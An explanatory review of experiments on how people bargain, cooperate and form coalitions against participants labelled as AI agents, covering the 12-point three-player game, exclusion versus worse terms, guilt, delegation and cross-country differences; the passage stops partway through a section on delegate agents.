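# Human coalitions against AI agents in groups, games and markets

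## What counts as a coalition against a machine

People increasingly bargain, play and trade in mixed groups of humans and AI agents, and they often know which participant is the machine. The humans may then deal only with one another, give the machine a smaller share, or act together to profit at its expense. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of behaviour among people for decades, largely through small games with money at stake. Researchers now use the same games to study groups that include a machine.

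*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) describes an experiment in which three parties divide 12 points, each worth some money. Two are people and the third is labelled "AI". Any two of them can settle the division, and the third has no veto. If the two people take six points each, the AI gets nothing. This may only look like a coalition against a machine, because under these rules someone will often get nothing whatever labels the players carry.

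### Terms

A coalition, in the broad sense, is two or more participants who reach an agreement, or act in step, in a way that binds or affects someone outside it. In a majority bargaining game, for example, the players divide a fixed sum, and any split that a majority accepts takes effect. Game theorists often use narrower definitions. Humphreys (2008), in *Coalitions*, a review for political scientists, reserves the word for agents whose agreement is enforced by an outside power. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, use it for a group that coordinates agreements among its own members and deals noncooperatively with everyone else. Humphreys's definition leaves out tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. A machine buyer still pays those prices, so the broad sense is more useful here.

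Exclusion means being left out of the final agreement and so receiving nothing from it. A player who is included can still do badly. The terms gap is the difference between what two kinds of participant, such as humans and machines, receive when the agreement includes both. Exclusion and a terms gap can each contribute to a machine penalty, which is the cooperation, inclusion or earnings that a participant loses because others take it for a machine.

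An AI agent may bargain for itself, or it may be a delegate that makes decisions for a principal, the person or firm that receives the outcome. If the agent is a delegate, the six-six split leaves its principal with zero.

### Why somebody is always exposed

Suppose the two people have agreed on (6, 6, 0), where the numbers are the points for the first person, the second person and the machine. The machine can offer the first person 7 points and keep 5. Both gain from moving to (7, 0, 5), but the second person gets nothing. The second person can then offer the machine (0, 6, 6), which gives it 6 points instead of 5 and leaves the first person with nothing. An even split of (4, 4, 4) is no more stable, because any two players can exclude the third and take 6 each.

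No cleverer division escapes the problem. Any pair can secure all 12 points for itself, so a split is stable only if every pair already holds at least 12 between them. Call the three shares a, b and c. Stability then requires

a + b ≥ 12, a + c ≥ 12 and b + c ≥ 12.

Adding the three conditions counts each share twice, which gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 36, so the shares must total at least 18, but there are only 12 points. Game theorists call the set of stable splits the core, and the core of this game is empty. Narahari (2012) reaches the same result in the lecture notes *The Core*, using a sum of 300. Satisfying every pair at once would take at least 450, or 150 for each player.

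The argument makes no use of who the players are. Three humans are exactly as exposed as two humans and a machine.

Players can still reach an agreement when the core is empty. According to Narahari, they may stay with a split that some pair could improve on because the agreement binds them or because they fear that further negotiation will leave them worse off. In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021), groups of three people played a game with an empty core 720 times, and only once did a group fail to reach a deal. More than 86% of the outcomes were two-player deals that left the third person out, even though a three-way deal was worth more in total (300 points against 260 in one version of the game).

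In that version, where the outsider got nothing, three-way deals were more common in the first round, but two-way deals had overtaken them by the second. In another version the outsider got 100 points, and two-way deals made up about 95% of outcomes, compared with 78% when the outsider got nothing. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still get points. So even when no machine is involved, people learn within a round or two to leave someone out.

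### How often chance leaves a player out

A group of three players has three possible pairs, and each player is left out of one. If two-player deals formed at random, each player would be left out of a third of them. So if a machine is left out of 33% of the two-player deals in its group, there is no measurable bias against it.

*An Experiment on Gender Representation in Majoritarian Bargaining* (Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues, 2023) applies this baseline to gender. Its players also divided 12 points. Two players closed a deal by holding the same split for ten seconds, while the points lost value every second. Silhouettes on the screen showed each player's gender. In groups of two men and one woman, random pairing would put the woman in 67% of two-player deals. At Maastricht University, the figure was 58%. The statistical evidence from Maastricht alone is marginal (p = 0.099), but a second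 run in Valencia produced a figure of 59% with stronger evidence (p = 0.036).

The one-third baseline applies only to two-player deals, since a deal that all three players join excludes nobody. In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, 57.8% of deals included all three players, so chance alone would leave any given player out of only about 14% of all deals. A researcher who compared a machine's exclusion rate across all deals with one third would miss a substantial bias.

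Even a rate of exclusion well above the baseline does not reveal a motive, because players may differ in how they bargain as well as in what they are. Baranski and colleagues examined the order of moves and found that men in Maastricht who made the opening offer proposed a deal with the woman 56% of the time, so they were not avoiding her. But pairs of a man and a woman tended to break up more often than pairs of men. Men left out of a deal were somewhat more likely than women to respond with a tempting counteroffer, and men in a deal were more willing to accept one. In a simplified model of the game, the estimated chance of accepting such a counteroffer is 57% for men and 2% for women, though the model is crude and the 2% probably reflects other factors too. In Valencia, where the rate of exclusion was nearly the same, men did prefer each other from the start, sending 57% of their opening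 offers to the other man.

An AI agent could be left out of a coalition because of how it plays, as in the Maastricht case. For instance, it might wait too long to make an offer, or stay loyal to partners who are less loyal in return. Its exclusion is evidence of bias only if a human who played the same way in the same seat would be excluded less often. The cleanest design holds behaviour fixed and varies only the label. Godazgar and colleagues did this by having humans play every seat, including the ones marked AI.

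### Four things that are easy to confuse

A machine may end up with little because it was unlucky in its partners. If the cause was how others treated it, there are at least four possible explanations, and each leaves different evidence.

The other players may leave the machine out of their deals. The measure compares the share of two-player deals that exclude the machine with the share that exclude a human in the same seat. Opening offers are also useful, because they show whom a player approached before anyone could refuse or defect.

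Humans may also include the machine in a deal but give it a smaller share. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the machine's share in deals that include it with a human's share in deals of the same kind. Either exclusion or a smaller share can occur without the other. In the experiment of Baranski and colleagues, women who made a two-player deal with a man received between 49% and 51% of the points on average. Men still earned about 12% more than women across the mixed groups, and nearly all of that gap came from women being left out of deals. A machine could show the reverse pattern if humans included it in almost every deal but always gave it a small share.

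Bad terms and exclusion are still related, because a player who can be left out has reason to accept less. Lu and Stancsics (2024) found in free-form bargaining among three players that those with more bargaining power earned more only when leaving someone out was a credible threat. Funaki and colleagues derive something similar in theory. In their 300-point game, one family of stable outcomes gives the third player between 0 and 40 points, a share that player might take because the alternative is nothing. This makes bad terms and exclusion hard to measure separately, because researchers observe terms only for deals that formed. A machine that gets in only by asking for little will seem to have been given bad terms, while one that insists on half will seem to have been excluded, though the humans' attitude may be the same in both cases.

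Humans might also jointly exploit the machine's predictable behaviour, but the 12-point game is a poor place to look for this. If a machine accepts any offer of 3 points or more, one person can pair with it and keep 9. The other person would then get nothing, so they have good reason to offer the machine 4, and the bidding raises the machine's share. Baranski and colleagues make a related point about people: someone willing to accept a lower share is a more attractive partner, so one would expect others to leave that person out less often. To exploit the machine together, the two humans would have to stop bidding against each other, perhaps by taking turns at 9 points. That would average 4.5 points each per round, less than the 6 each they could get by leaving the machine out and splitting the 12 points equally.

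In joint exploitation, the humans need the machine because their gain comes from it. For example, if a purchasing program raises the price it offers whenever supply runs short, sellers can hold back stock at the same time to trigger the rise. To test whether sellers are exploiting this rule or merely dislike dealing with a machine, an experiment can change the rule while still labeling the program as a machine. Sellers who were exploiting the rule will change what they do, while the others have no reason to.

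Players may also attack a machine because it is winning. People gang up on human leaders too, as they do in multiplayer strategy games. If the lead is the reason, a human in the same position should draw about as many attacks, and the machine should draw fewer once it falls behind. Some experiments rule this explanation out by design. Baranski and colleagues reshuffled their groups after every round and paid for a single round picked at random, so no player could build up a lead worth attacking. A study of a long game with a running score can't separate the effect of the lead from the effect of being labeled a machine unless it compares the machine with human players in equally strong positions.

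### Open agreement and parallel behaviour

Two people who split 12 points have agreed with each other, but it is less clear whether they have agreed to act against the machine, the third player. The split would be the same if each privately preferred a human partner and they had no understanding about the machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another occasion, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a performance. An observer who recorded only who ran where could not tell the two scenes apart, yet only the dancers are acting together. For Searle, the difference lies in what they intend, since each dancer is taking part in something that "we" are doing. Other philosophers dispute his account of that intention,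 but the example still suggests that experimenters cannot establish a joint plan from a table of final payoffs alone.

Courts have faced the same difficulty. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who allege an antitrust conspiracy cannot rely only on parallel conduct and a bare assertion that the firms conspired. They must place the conduct in a context that suggests "a preceding agreement", as Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson* reports.

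In a mixed group, the best evidence of that kind would be a message in which one person proposes to another that they shut the machine out. Many bargaining experiments, including the gender experiment, allow no messages and so can't produce this evidence. Behavior can provide partial evidence. Humphreys takes up a test that the political scientist Keith Krehbiel proposed for parties in a legislature, which is to look for members who vote against their own preferences and in line with the group's goals. In the 12-point game, the equivalent is a person who keeps a 6-6 deal with another human while the machine is offering 7. That person appears to be giving up a point to keep the machine out.

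People may refuse the machine's offer of 7 for reasons unrelated to its being a machine. Tremewan and Vanberg, who studied coalition formation in similar games, found evidence that loyalty can help hold an existing coalition together. A cautious player may also suspect that whoever offers 7 will soon defect. Both motives would apply to a human outsider making the same offer, so refusals, like exclusions, need to be compared with how people treat a human in the same position. If people turn down 7 from the machine more often than 7 from a human, the label matters to them. That still wouldn't show a pact, because each of them could be refusing alone.

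The distinction affects how an outside player might split the pair. Two people who merely prefer each other's company may separate as soon as one of them gets a good enough offer. If they have promised each other to refuse, the offer also has to outweigh whatever that person would lose by breaking the promise.

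## Why people treat a known machine differently

Two people who leave a machine out of a deal, whether or not they agreed to do so, need some reason to prefer each other. They may expect a machine to play differently from a human, feel less guilty about costing it money, or see it as an outsider to their group. These reasons predict different behaviour, and experimenters have partly distinguished between them.

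Most of the evidence comes from games between one person and one or more programs. Economists have run such games for over fifty years, largely because using a program lets them control one side of the game. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviewed 90 of these experiments, excluding any that deceived participants about whom they were facing. People generally played more selfishly against computers than against humans, and their choices came closer to maximising their own earnings. They often learned to exploit the programs, even ones that adapted to their choices. In one market experiment, people outperformed many simple learning programs but couldn't beat one that worked by imitation.

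March's clearest figure comes from public goods games, in which each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. When the other players were computers that copied contributions people had made in an earlier experiment, human players contributed about 50% less than in all-human groups. Economists usually attribute the remaining contributions to confusion about the rules, since players had almost nobody to be generous to.

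People cooperated less with machines in these games, but the results don't show why. Replacing human partners with programs also meant that the partners couldn't reciprocate and that usually no person received their earnings. March points out that few of the 90 studies set out to learn how people respond to machines.

### Expecting different play

Someone who expects a machine to play differently has reason to treat it differently, even without ill will. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, looked for such expectations in a three-player guessing game. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. The target can't be above 67, so it makes little sense to pick a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't be above 44, and repeating this reasoning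 leads to 0. The best number to pick depends on how low a player expects the others to go.

In the experiment, 72 students played this game against two other students and then against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against humans and 23 against the models (p = 0.004), and the share choosing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they did so because the models could reason their way to that answer. Four said they expected the models to cooperate by settling on a number that would split the prize three ways. One expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. That suspicion could give people a defensive reason to form their own coalition.

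The students overestimated the models. Both models chose 50, so any student who picked a number below 50 won. Both models are now several generations old, and people may hold different beliefs about current ones.

A more serious problem is that everyone played against humans first, so some of the drop may come from having had longer to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against humans was the very first task. Without that session, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). At most, the experiment shows that people change their strategy because they expect more sophisticated play, not that they cooperate less with machines or give them worse terms.

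Expectations can also work in a machine's favour. March describes an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Participants cooperated more when they had a 50% chance of meeting a program that played tit for tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move) than when they knew they would meet only humans. In three-player bargaining, people might seek out a machine that they expect to keep its agreements, or avoid one that they expect to hold out for every point.

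### Weaker guilt

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people treat machines selfishly because they expect machines to be selfish and defend themselves by being selfish first, or because they expect machines to cooperate and take advantage of it. In nine experiments, almost 2,000 participants played a single game for real money against either a person or an AI agent. The agent imitated the choices that people had made in the same game.

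Their Trust game separates the two explanations most cleanly. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for their partner. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so cooperating in return carries no risk.

When the first player was human, 75% of second players chose the even split, compared with only 34% when the first player was an AI agent. Yet beforehand, similar shares had expected cooperation from a human (79%) and from the AI (83%). Second players who rejected the even split gained an extra 30 points, worth 60 cents.

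This difference is large enough to make cooperation a mistake for a machine in the first seat. If the machine passes the decision on, it can expect about 0.34 × 70 = 24 points, less than the 30 it would get by ending the game. A human in the same seat can expect about 53. An agent that learned from experience would stop cooperating with people, and neither side would get the 70 points available to each.

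The gap was smaller in games where both players moved at the same time. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 49% with humans and 36% with AI agents. In Chicken, where two players who both refuse to give way get nothing, the figures were 69% and 56%. People who expected their partner to cooperate still cooperated less with AI agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, 71% of them cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI.

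People may not think they owe the first player in the Trust game anything, because that player could be acting only in its own interest, hoping to turn 30 points into 70. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the partner does a favour that can't increase its own earnings. The participant then chooses between sharing the proceeds equally and taking everything. When the partner was human, 43% shared, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who took everything reported feeling less guilty if their partner was an AI. In 2016, de Melo and colleagues had also found that people felt less guilty about exploiting machines than about exploiting humans.

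Still, people reported their guilt after they had chosen, so the lack of guilt may not have caused the choice. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may instead think a human who cooperates has weighed their own interests and given something up, while a machine has only done what someone programmed it to do. On that view, the machine has made no sacrifice to reciprocate. Both accounts predict the same choices in a game played once.

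In these results, participants cooperated less with a machine, and the machine penalty was large in the Trust game. Each participant decided alone, so they could not form a coalition.

### When a person receives the machine's earnings

Cheating a program out of points may be harmless if nobody receives the points. If the program acts for a person or organization, they bear the loss, so people might behave better. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution it represented, and these participants still exploited it in the Trust game. But people might care more about an individual than about a remote beneficiary such as an institution.

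Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested this at the University of Osaka with 78 participants and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A third of the participants bargained with each other and a third with the AI. The rest also bargained with the AI, but under a payment rule that could pass the AI's earnings to another participant.

In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer. If the second player rejected it, they made a counteroffer. If the first player rejected the counteroffer, they made a final offer. If the second player rejected that too, both got nothing. Each delay multiplied the value of the points by 0.6 for the first player and 0.4 for the second.

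Working backward from the last stage shows what purely selfish players would do. In that stage, the first player could keep nearly all 100 points, because the second player's only alternative is nothing. After two delays, those points are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 to the first player. To reach a deal one stage earlier, the second player would have to offer 60 points, which are also worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 to the first player, and would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. So the first player can open by offering just 16 points, and a selfish second player has no reason to refuse.

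Almost nobody offered as little as the selfish calculation requires. Opening offers averaged 41.7 points to humans and 38.2 to the AI, and 27 out of 130 offers to humans were even splits, compared with 9 to the AI. People offered the AI only 3.5 points less on average, which was still more than twice the selfish amount. They may have offered this much partly out of caution, since the AI rejected about one in six offers below 50.

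Participants accepted 86.0% of the AI's offers below 50 points, about the same as the 85.3% they accepted from humans. When another person might receive the AI's earnings, acceptance rose to 97.6%, but the average offer people made to the AI hardly changed, at 38.3 points.

A human beneficiary affects acceptances but not offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's position is so strong that people press their advantage whoever benefits, whereas rejecting an offer makes the harm to someone else more obvious.

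The evidence for this is fairly weak. The instructions stated only that a participant's own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings. People had to infer that the same was true of others, and so that the AI's points could go to another participant. Each condition also had only 26 people, who each made several decisions, so the counts of offers overstate the amount of independent evidence. Other results are also mixed. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a human.

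If the result holds up, it may matter more for exclusion than for the terms gap, because excluding a delegate harms its principal much as rejecting its offer does. But someone who rejects an offer also loses their own share, while two people who exclude the machine can split its share, and that gain could easily outweigh their concern for the principal.

### Us and them

Of the three motives, group identity best fits the idea of a human coalition, because it concerns how the humans feel about each other. In six studies with 3,312 participants, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) found that making robot workers more salient strengthened people's sense of a common humanity. Two strangers in a mixed group might feel something similar when they notice the third participant is a machine. But feeling closer to other humans doesn't necessarily mean treating a machine worse, and the studies don't show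 people organising against one.

Fraune's experiments, also from 2020, put humans and robots on teams together. People felt less competitive towards robots on their own team than towards humans on the other team, so being on the same team could matter more than being human. The 12-point bargaining game assigns no teams, and if the players are strangers, the label "AI" may be one of the few things that distinguishes one player from another. In a workplace where one person and an AI agent have negotiated together for months, the outsider could well be the other human.

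Karpus and colleagues argue that the exploitation they observed doesn't look like ordinary out-group bias. In earlier research with the same games, people cooperated less with outsiders because they expected outsiders to cooperate less, but participants facing an AI didn't expect it to cooperate less.

Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people simply want to beat machines. In Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate get 100 points each. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gets only 50, but the partner gets nothing. Somebody who cared mostly about coming out ahead of the machine would give up those 50 points. Few people did. 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with humans, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, 91% cooperated with the AI and 98% with humans. The researchers attribute this gap to participants being less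 confident in their predictions about the AI.

This makes rivalry an unlikely explanation for the results in the Trust game. It is weaker evidence against group loyalty, because a person playing against a single machine has no fellow human to favour.

### Averages and exceptions

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies comparing how people respond to human and artificial partners. Every study involved one participant and one partner, and the two kinds of partner performed equally well. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, so −0.5 means the average response to an artificial partner was half a standard deviation lower than to a human one.

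| Response | Effect of an artificial partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as giving money away | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

People helped artificial partners less and felt less moral concern for them, but trusted them about as much as they trusted humans. This broadly agrees with Karpus and colleagues, whose participants also expected machines to cooperate. The small effect for economic games seems harder to reconcile with a drop from 75% to 34% in the Trust game. One likely reason is that such games involve very different decisions, and averaging across them would hide much of the difference. First players in the Trust game, who stood to gain from cooperating, treated humans and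 AI agents alike, and only second players could profit from a partner who had already committed.

Zhou and colleagues also found that people in adversarial interactions were more satisfied when their opponent was artificial. People may be more comfortable opposing a machine than a person, which could make it easier to join others against one. But being satisfied with an opponent doesn't show that people would combine against it. The estimate for prosocial behaviour is also based on only nine studies, and the literature search ended in February 2024, so the analysis provides little evidence about agents built on recent language models.

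Newer experiments suggest that the penalty depends on how the agent behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that in an experiment with 1,152 people, fair agents drew as much cooperation as humans did, while selfish and fully cooperative agents did not. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 126 participants, cooperation with GPT-5.2 started near the level between humans. The agent's label also had an effect in *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where 30 participants cooperated differently depending on which of three labels the same language model was given.

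The pattern also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared the results with those of 604 participants from the United States. They translated the earlier instructions into Japanese and kept the stakes comparable.

The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit AI agents, though perhaps less than Americans did. Instead, the Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans. They also felt much the same about exploiting either, while the Americans felt bad only about exploiting humans. Guilt and behaviour varied together, which gives some support to the idea that weaker guilt drives the exploitation. The comparison shows that the tendency to exploit machines isn't universal,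 at least in these games, but it can't establish the cause because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways.

### Adding a second human

In a two-player game, a person who feels no guilt towards the machine takes more from it. When a second human is present, the same lack of guilt can have two opposing effects.

Suppose a person can split 12 points evenly with the other human, for 6 points each, or pair with a machine that will accept m points and keep the remaining 12 − m. Let g be the number of points the person would give up to avoid the guilt of leaving the other human out, and suppose they feel no guilt at all about leaving out the machine. They will then prefer the human partner if

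6 > 12 − m − g, which is the same as g > 6 − m.

If the machine accepts only an even share, m is 6 and the slightest guilt is enough for people to leave it out. If it accepts 4 points, the guilt has to be worth more than 2 points. So weaker guilt towards machines could lead people to exclude the machine, or to choose it as a partner and give it a poor deal. The outcome depends on how people weigh points against the feelings of someone they leave out, which can't be measured in a game without a second human.

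Adding more machines doesn't solve the problem. The guessing game had three players, but when students faced the language models, each student was the only human in the group. No student could propose a deal to another person, or turn down a machine's good offer out of loyalty to that person. The same is true of the bargaining experiment in Osaka.

Two-player bargaining comes closest to exclusion when people can choose their opponent. Fu and colleagues cite work by Erlei and colleagues (2022) in which many people preferred to bargain with a human rather than an autonomous AI, even if it cost them money. A coalition could build on that preference, but the finding doesn't show whether two such people would find each other, or whether one would abandon the other when the machine made a better offer.

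People in a group may even take the machine's side. Brogan, in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, describes an experiment, also led by Zhou, that used a virtual ball-tossing game. When an AI bot was excluded from the game, human participants showed sympathy and protected it. However, throwing a ball to a bot requires very little sacrifice, while making a two-player deal with one shuts out a person.

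## Three-player bargaining when some players are labelled AI

Adding a second human lets a player favour another person over the AI. Godazgar and colleagues had 2,234 people play the 12-point game online in 776 groups. Any two of the three players could decide how to divide the points, and labels presented some of the players as AI.

### How the experiment worked

Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and its players could not chat. They saw a triangular grid where each cell stood for one way to split the 12 points. They proposed a split by clicking its cell, and could move or withdraw at any time. Once two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the round ended and the split took effect. The third player got nothing unless they joined the other two on that cell before the ten seconds ran out.

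A point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over 120 seconds. Judging by the average value at the close, a typical deal took about 22 seconds, including the ten-second hold. One round, picked at random, determined each player's bonus, which could reach £3.06.

The screen showed "Human" or "AI" beside each opponent, but every player was a person. Players saw themselves marked "You" and didn't know which label the others saw for them. One player was labelled AI in 289 groups, and two were in 306. In the remaining 181, all three players had the same label.

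Participants got their seats at random, so the people behind the two labels were alike on average. If players labelled AI earned less, it had to be because of how others responded to the label.

The design can't show how people would treat a real AI agent, which would probably play differently from a person. In the two-player experiment by Fu and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 points out of 100 in 253 of 260 rounds, and opponents can learn to exploit such regularity. A real agent could also adjust for being a machine by opening with a more generous offer to offset a cool reception. A player labelled AI who faced two opponents labelled human had no reason to do this, because to that player the group looked like three people.

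### Smaller offers and fewer deals

The penalty appeared in players' first proposals of a round, which gave opponents labelled human 0.73 more points than opponents labelled AI (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.85). When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the human 3.33 points and the AI 2.39 on average, and kept about 6.3.

That is a reduction of 28%. In the Osaka experiment, people's opening offers to the AI were only about 8% lower than their offers to humans. The games differ in many ways, but it probably matters a lot that the proposer in the 12-point game can turn to someone else, while in two-player bargaining the machine can delay or sink the deal by refusing a bad offer.

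Players offered less to opponents labelled AI even when there was no human to favour. Those facing two opponents labelled AI offered each about half a point less than those facing two labelled human. When players faced one of each, they offered the AI about 0.8 points less than the human. So people seem to offer a machine less in any case, and less still when a human is competing for the same points. The half-point figure is rougher than the main estimate because it compares different groups.

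In mixed groups, players labelled AI were also part of the final deal less often (83.5% of rounds) than players labelled human (88.2%). The difference seems small partly because more than half of all deals included all three players.

Two-player deals show the preference more clearly. In groups with two players labelled human and one labelled AI, 62.9% of the two-player deals that the "humans" joined were with each other, compared with 50% if they had chosen partners at random. That percentage counts each deal between two "humans" twice, once for each partner. Counted once, these deals made up about 46% of all two-player deals in their groups, compared with 33% by chance. Across all rounds in these groups, the player labelled AI was left out of the deal 19% of the time, when about 14% would be expected by chance.

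Players labelled AI who faced one opponent of each kind showed much the same preference in their opening offers, which gave 3.23 points to the human and 2.58 to the AI. Yet only 52.8% of their two-player deals were with the human, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A likely reason is that both partners must agree to a deal. When two players are labelled human, each is the other's only human opponent, so the preference is mutual. When two are labelled AI, both may favour the third player, but that player faces two opponents labelled AI and has no reason to favour either. Godazgar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

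The extra deals between players labelled human show that the label influenced who formed coalitions, but not that these players made a pact against those labelled AI, because players could communicate only through the grid. Pairs labelled human were also not much more loyal than other pairs. Their provisional deals broke up 13.4% of the time, compared with about 16% for mixed pairs and 18.0% for pairs labelled AI, though these figures combine different kinds of groups.

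Some of the exclusions may have been unintended. If pairs had always divided all 12 points between themselves, each member would have kept 6 on average, but the actual averages were 5.4 with an AI partner and 5.3 with a human. The missing points must have been allotted to the third player, who never joined and so never received them. In some of these rounds, the pair may have left a share open, and the third player may have judged it too small or reacted too slowly. Players labelled AI received lower offers, which gave them more reason to hold out and could explain some of their exclusion.

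### Less money from the same agreements

When players labelled AI did join a deal, they earned £0.873 on average, compared with £0.996 for players labelled human. Multiplying pay by the rate of inclusion gives the expected earnings per round:

labelled human: 0.882 × £0.996 = £0.878

labelled AI: 0.835 × £0.873 = £0.729

The gap is about £0.15. Averaged by participant instead of by round, players labelled AI earned £0.725 and the others earned £0.879, so being labelled AI cost a player about 18% of earnings.

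Exclusion accounts for 29% of the gap and worse terms for 71%. The exclusion part is the difference in inclusion rates multiplied by the average of the two pay figures, or 0.047 × £0.9345 = £0.044. The rest is the difference in pay multiplied by the average inclusion rate, or £0.123 × 0.8585 = £0.106. Using one group's figures as weights instead of the averages would keep exclusion's share between 27% and 31%.

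The pay gap between players labelled human and those labelled AI was still £0.117 when Godazgar and colleagues looked only at deals that all three players had joined. Players labelled human getting into more two-player deals, which pay each player more because fewer people share them, therefore can't explain most of the overall gap.

In those three-player deals, the second person to arrive at the final split received about 1.0 point less than the first, and the last received about 2.6 points less than the first. With 12 points to share, that implies an average division of roughly 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6. The third player joined 4.8 seconds after the second on average, about halfway through the countdown. By then two people had agreed, and the third had a few seconds to take what was on offer, tempt one of them away or risk getting nothing.

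Players labelled AI were no more likely than others to join last, but they received 0.55 fewer points than other players who joined at the same place in the order.

Players therefore agreed to many of the worse terms under the threat of exclusion. The 29% measures only what they lost by missing deals, not what they gave up to avoid missing them. The decomposition can't separate these concessions from losses caused by a plain unwillingness to give a machine an equal share.

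Godazgar and colleagues also predicted that people would keep more for themselves in two-player deals with an AI. The results didn't clearly support this. The estimated difference was 0.18 points, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.39 (p = 0.089). Under the one-sided test planned in advance, the result for points would have passed the usual threshold (p = 0.044), but the result for money would not (p = 0.076).

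The large gap in terms barely shows up in deals with a single AI partner, possibly because the people labelled AI did not know they had been labelled that way. They had no reason to accept less than anyone else, so offers that exploited them may have failed. An actual agent programmed to accept any positive offer might join more deals and do worse in each.

### When most of the group is human

The penalty was nearly twice as large when the other two players were both labelled human as when one of them was labelled AI. The table gives average earnings per round, counting missed deals as zero.

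| Labels in the group | Players labelled human | Players labelled AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human | £0.805 | – | – |
| Two human, one AI | £0.882 | £0.659 | £0.223 |
| One human, two AI | £0.873 | £0.756 | £0.117 |
| Three AI | – | £0.768 | – |

The player labelled AI earned 25% less than the others in groups with a human majority, while the difference was 13% in groups with an AI majority. In a statistical model, the gap differed between the two kinds of group by an estimated £0.113, with a wide interval from £0.029 to £0.197.

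The first two rows show that the two players labelled human each earned about £0.077 more per round than players in all-human groups, or £0.154 more together, while the player labelled AI earned £0.146 less. The total was about £2.42 in both kinds of group. So the label hardly affected how much the group earned, but it seems to have shifted money from the player labelled AI to the other two. This is the closest the experiment came to showing humans profiting together at a machine's expense, though they didn't need to coordinate.

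The gap showed no clear change over the ten rounds. It fell by an estimated £0.004 per round, with an interval from a fall of £0.012 to a rise of £0.004. The player labelled AI was in fact a person, and the others had ten rounds to notice that it played like one, but this did little to improve its treatment. Players labelled human came to favour each other more in their opening offers, where their premium for human opponents grew by 0.054 points a round, or about half a point between the first round and the last.

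### Why women lost out in a different way

Godazgar and colleagues took their game from the gender experiment, so the two sets of results can be compared. Baranski and colleagues found that in groups of two men and one woman, men earned 22% more than women in Maastricht and 15% more in Valencia, largely because women were left out of deals more often. When deals included all three players, women's average share was between 29% and 34%, not reliably different from a third.

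The bias in choosing partners was at least as strong against players labelled AI as against women. In Maastricht, the lone woman missed 42% of the two-player deals in her group. The lone player labelled AI missed about 46%. These figures don't support a contrast in which people exclude women but underpay machines.

Two players made a deal without the third in about 80% of agreements in the gender experiment, compared with roughly 42% in the AI experiment. If the AI experiment had also had 80% two-player deals, and the AI had still been left out of 46% of them, it would have got nothing in about 37% of rounds instead of 19%. Exclusion would then have accounted for much more of the gap.

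The people in the AI experiment may have shared more widely because their groups stayed together for all ten rounds, so someone left with nothing could retaliate in the next round. Baranski and colleagues formed new groups every round. With experience, three-player deals became more common in the fixed groups, while two-player deals became more common in the reshuffled ones. But the participants and stakes also differed, with students bargaining over €36 in one experiment and a broader group of adults bargaining over about £3 in the other. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

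The difference in shares is harder to explain away. Women who joined a deal received close to an equal share, while players labelled AI did not, even when everyone agreed to the split. A rule guaranteeing AI players a place in every deal would not change that part of the penalty.

Equal access to the bargaining process may not help much either. In a follow-up experiment, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues (2023) let all three players make an opening proposal at the same time, to remove the advantage men had gained by moving first more often. The earnings gap didn't close. Hiding the players' gender did remove the bias in their choice of partners.

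### Agents that bargain for someone

Godazgar and colleagues expected a smaller penalty for players presented as delegates. They told about half the groups that the AI players might be agents acting on their own, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. They told both halves that the agents had been trained on human play.

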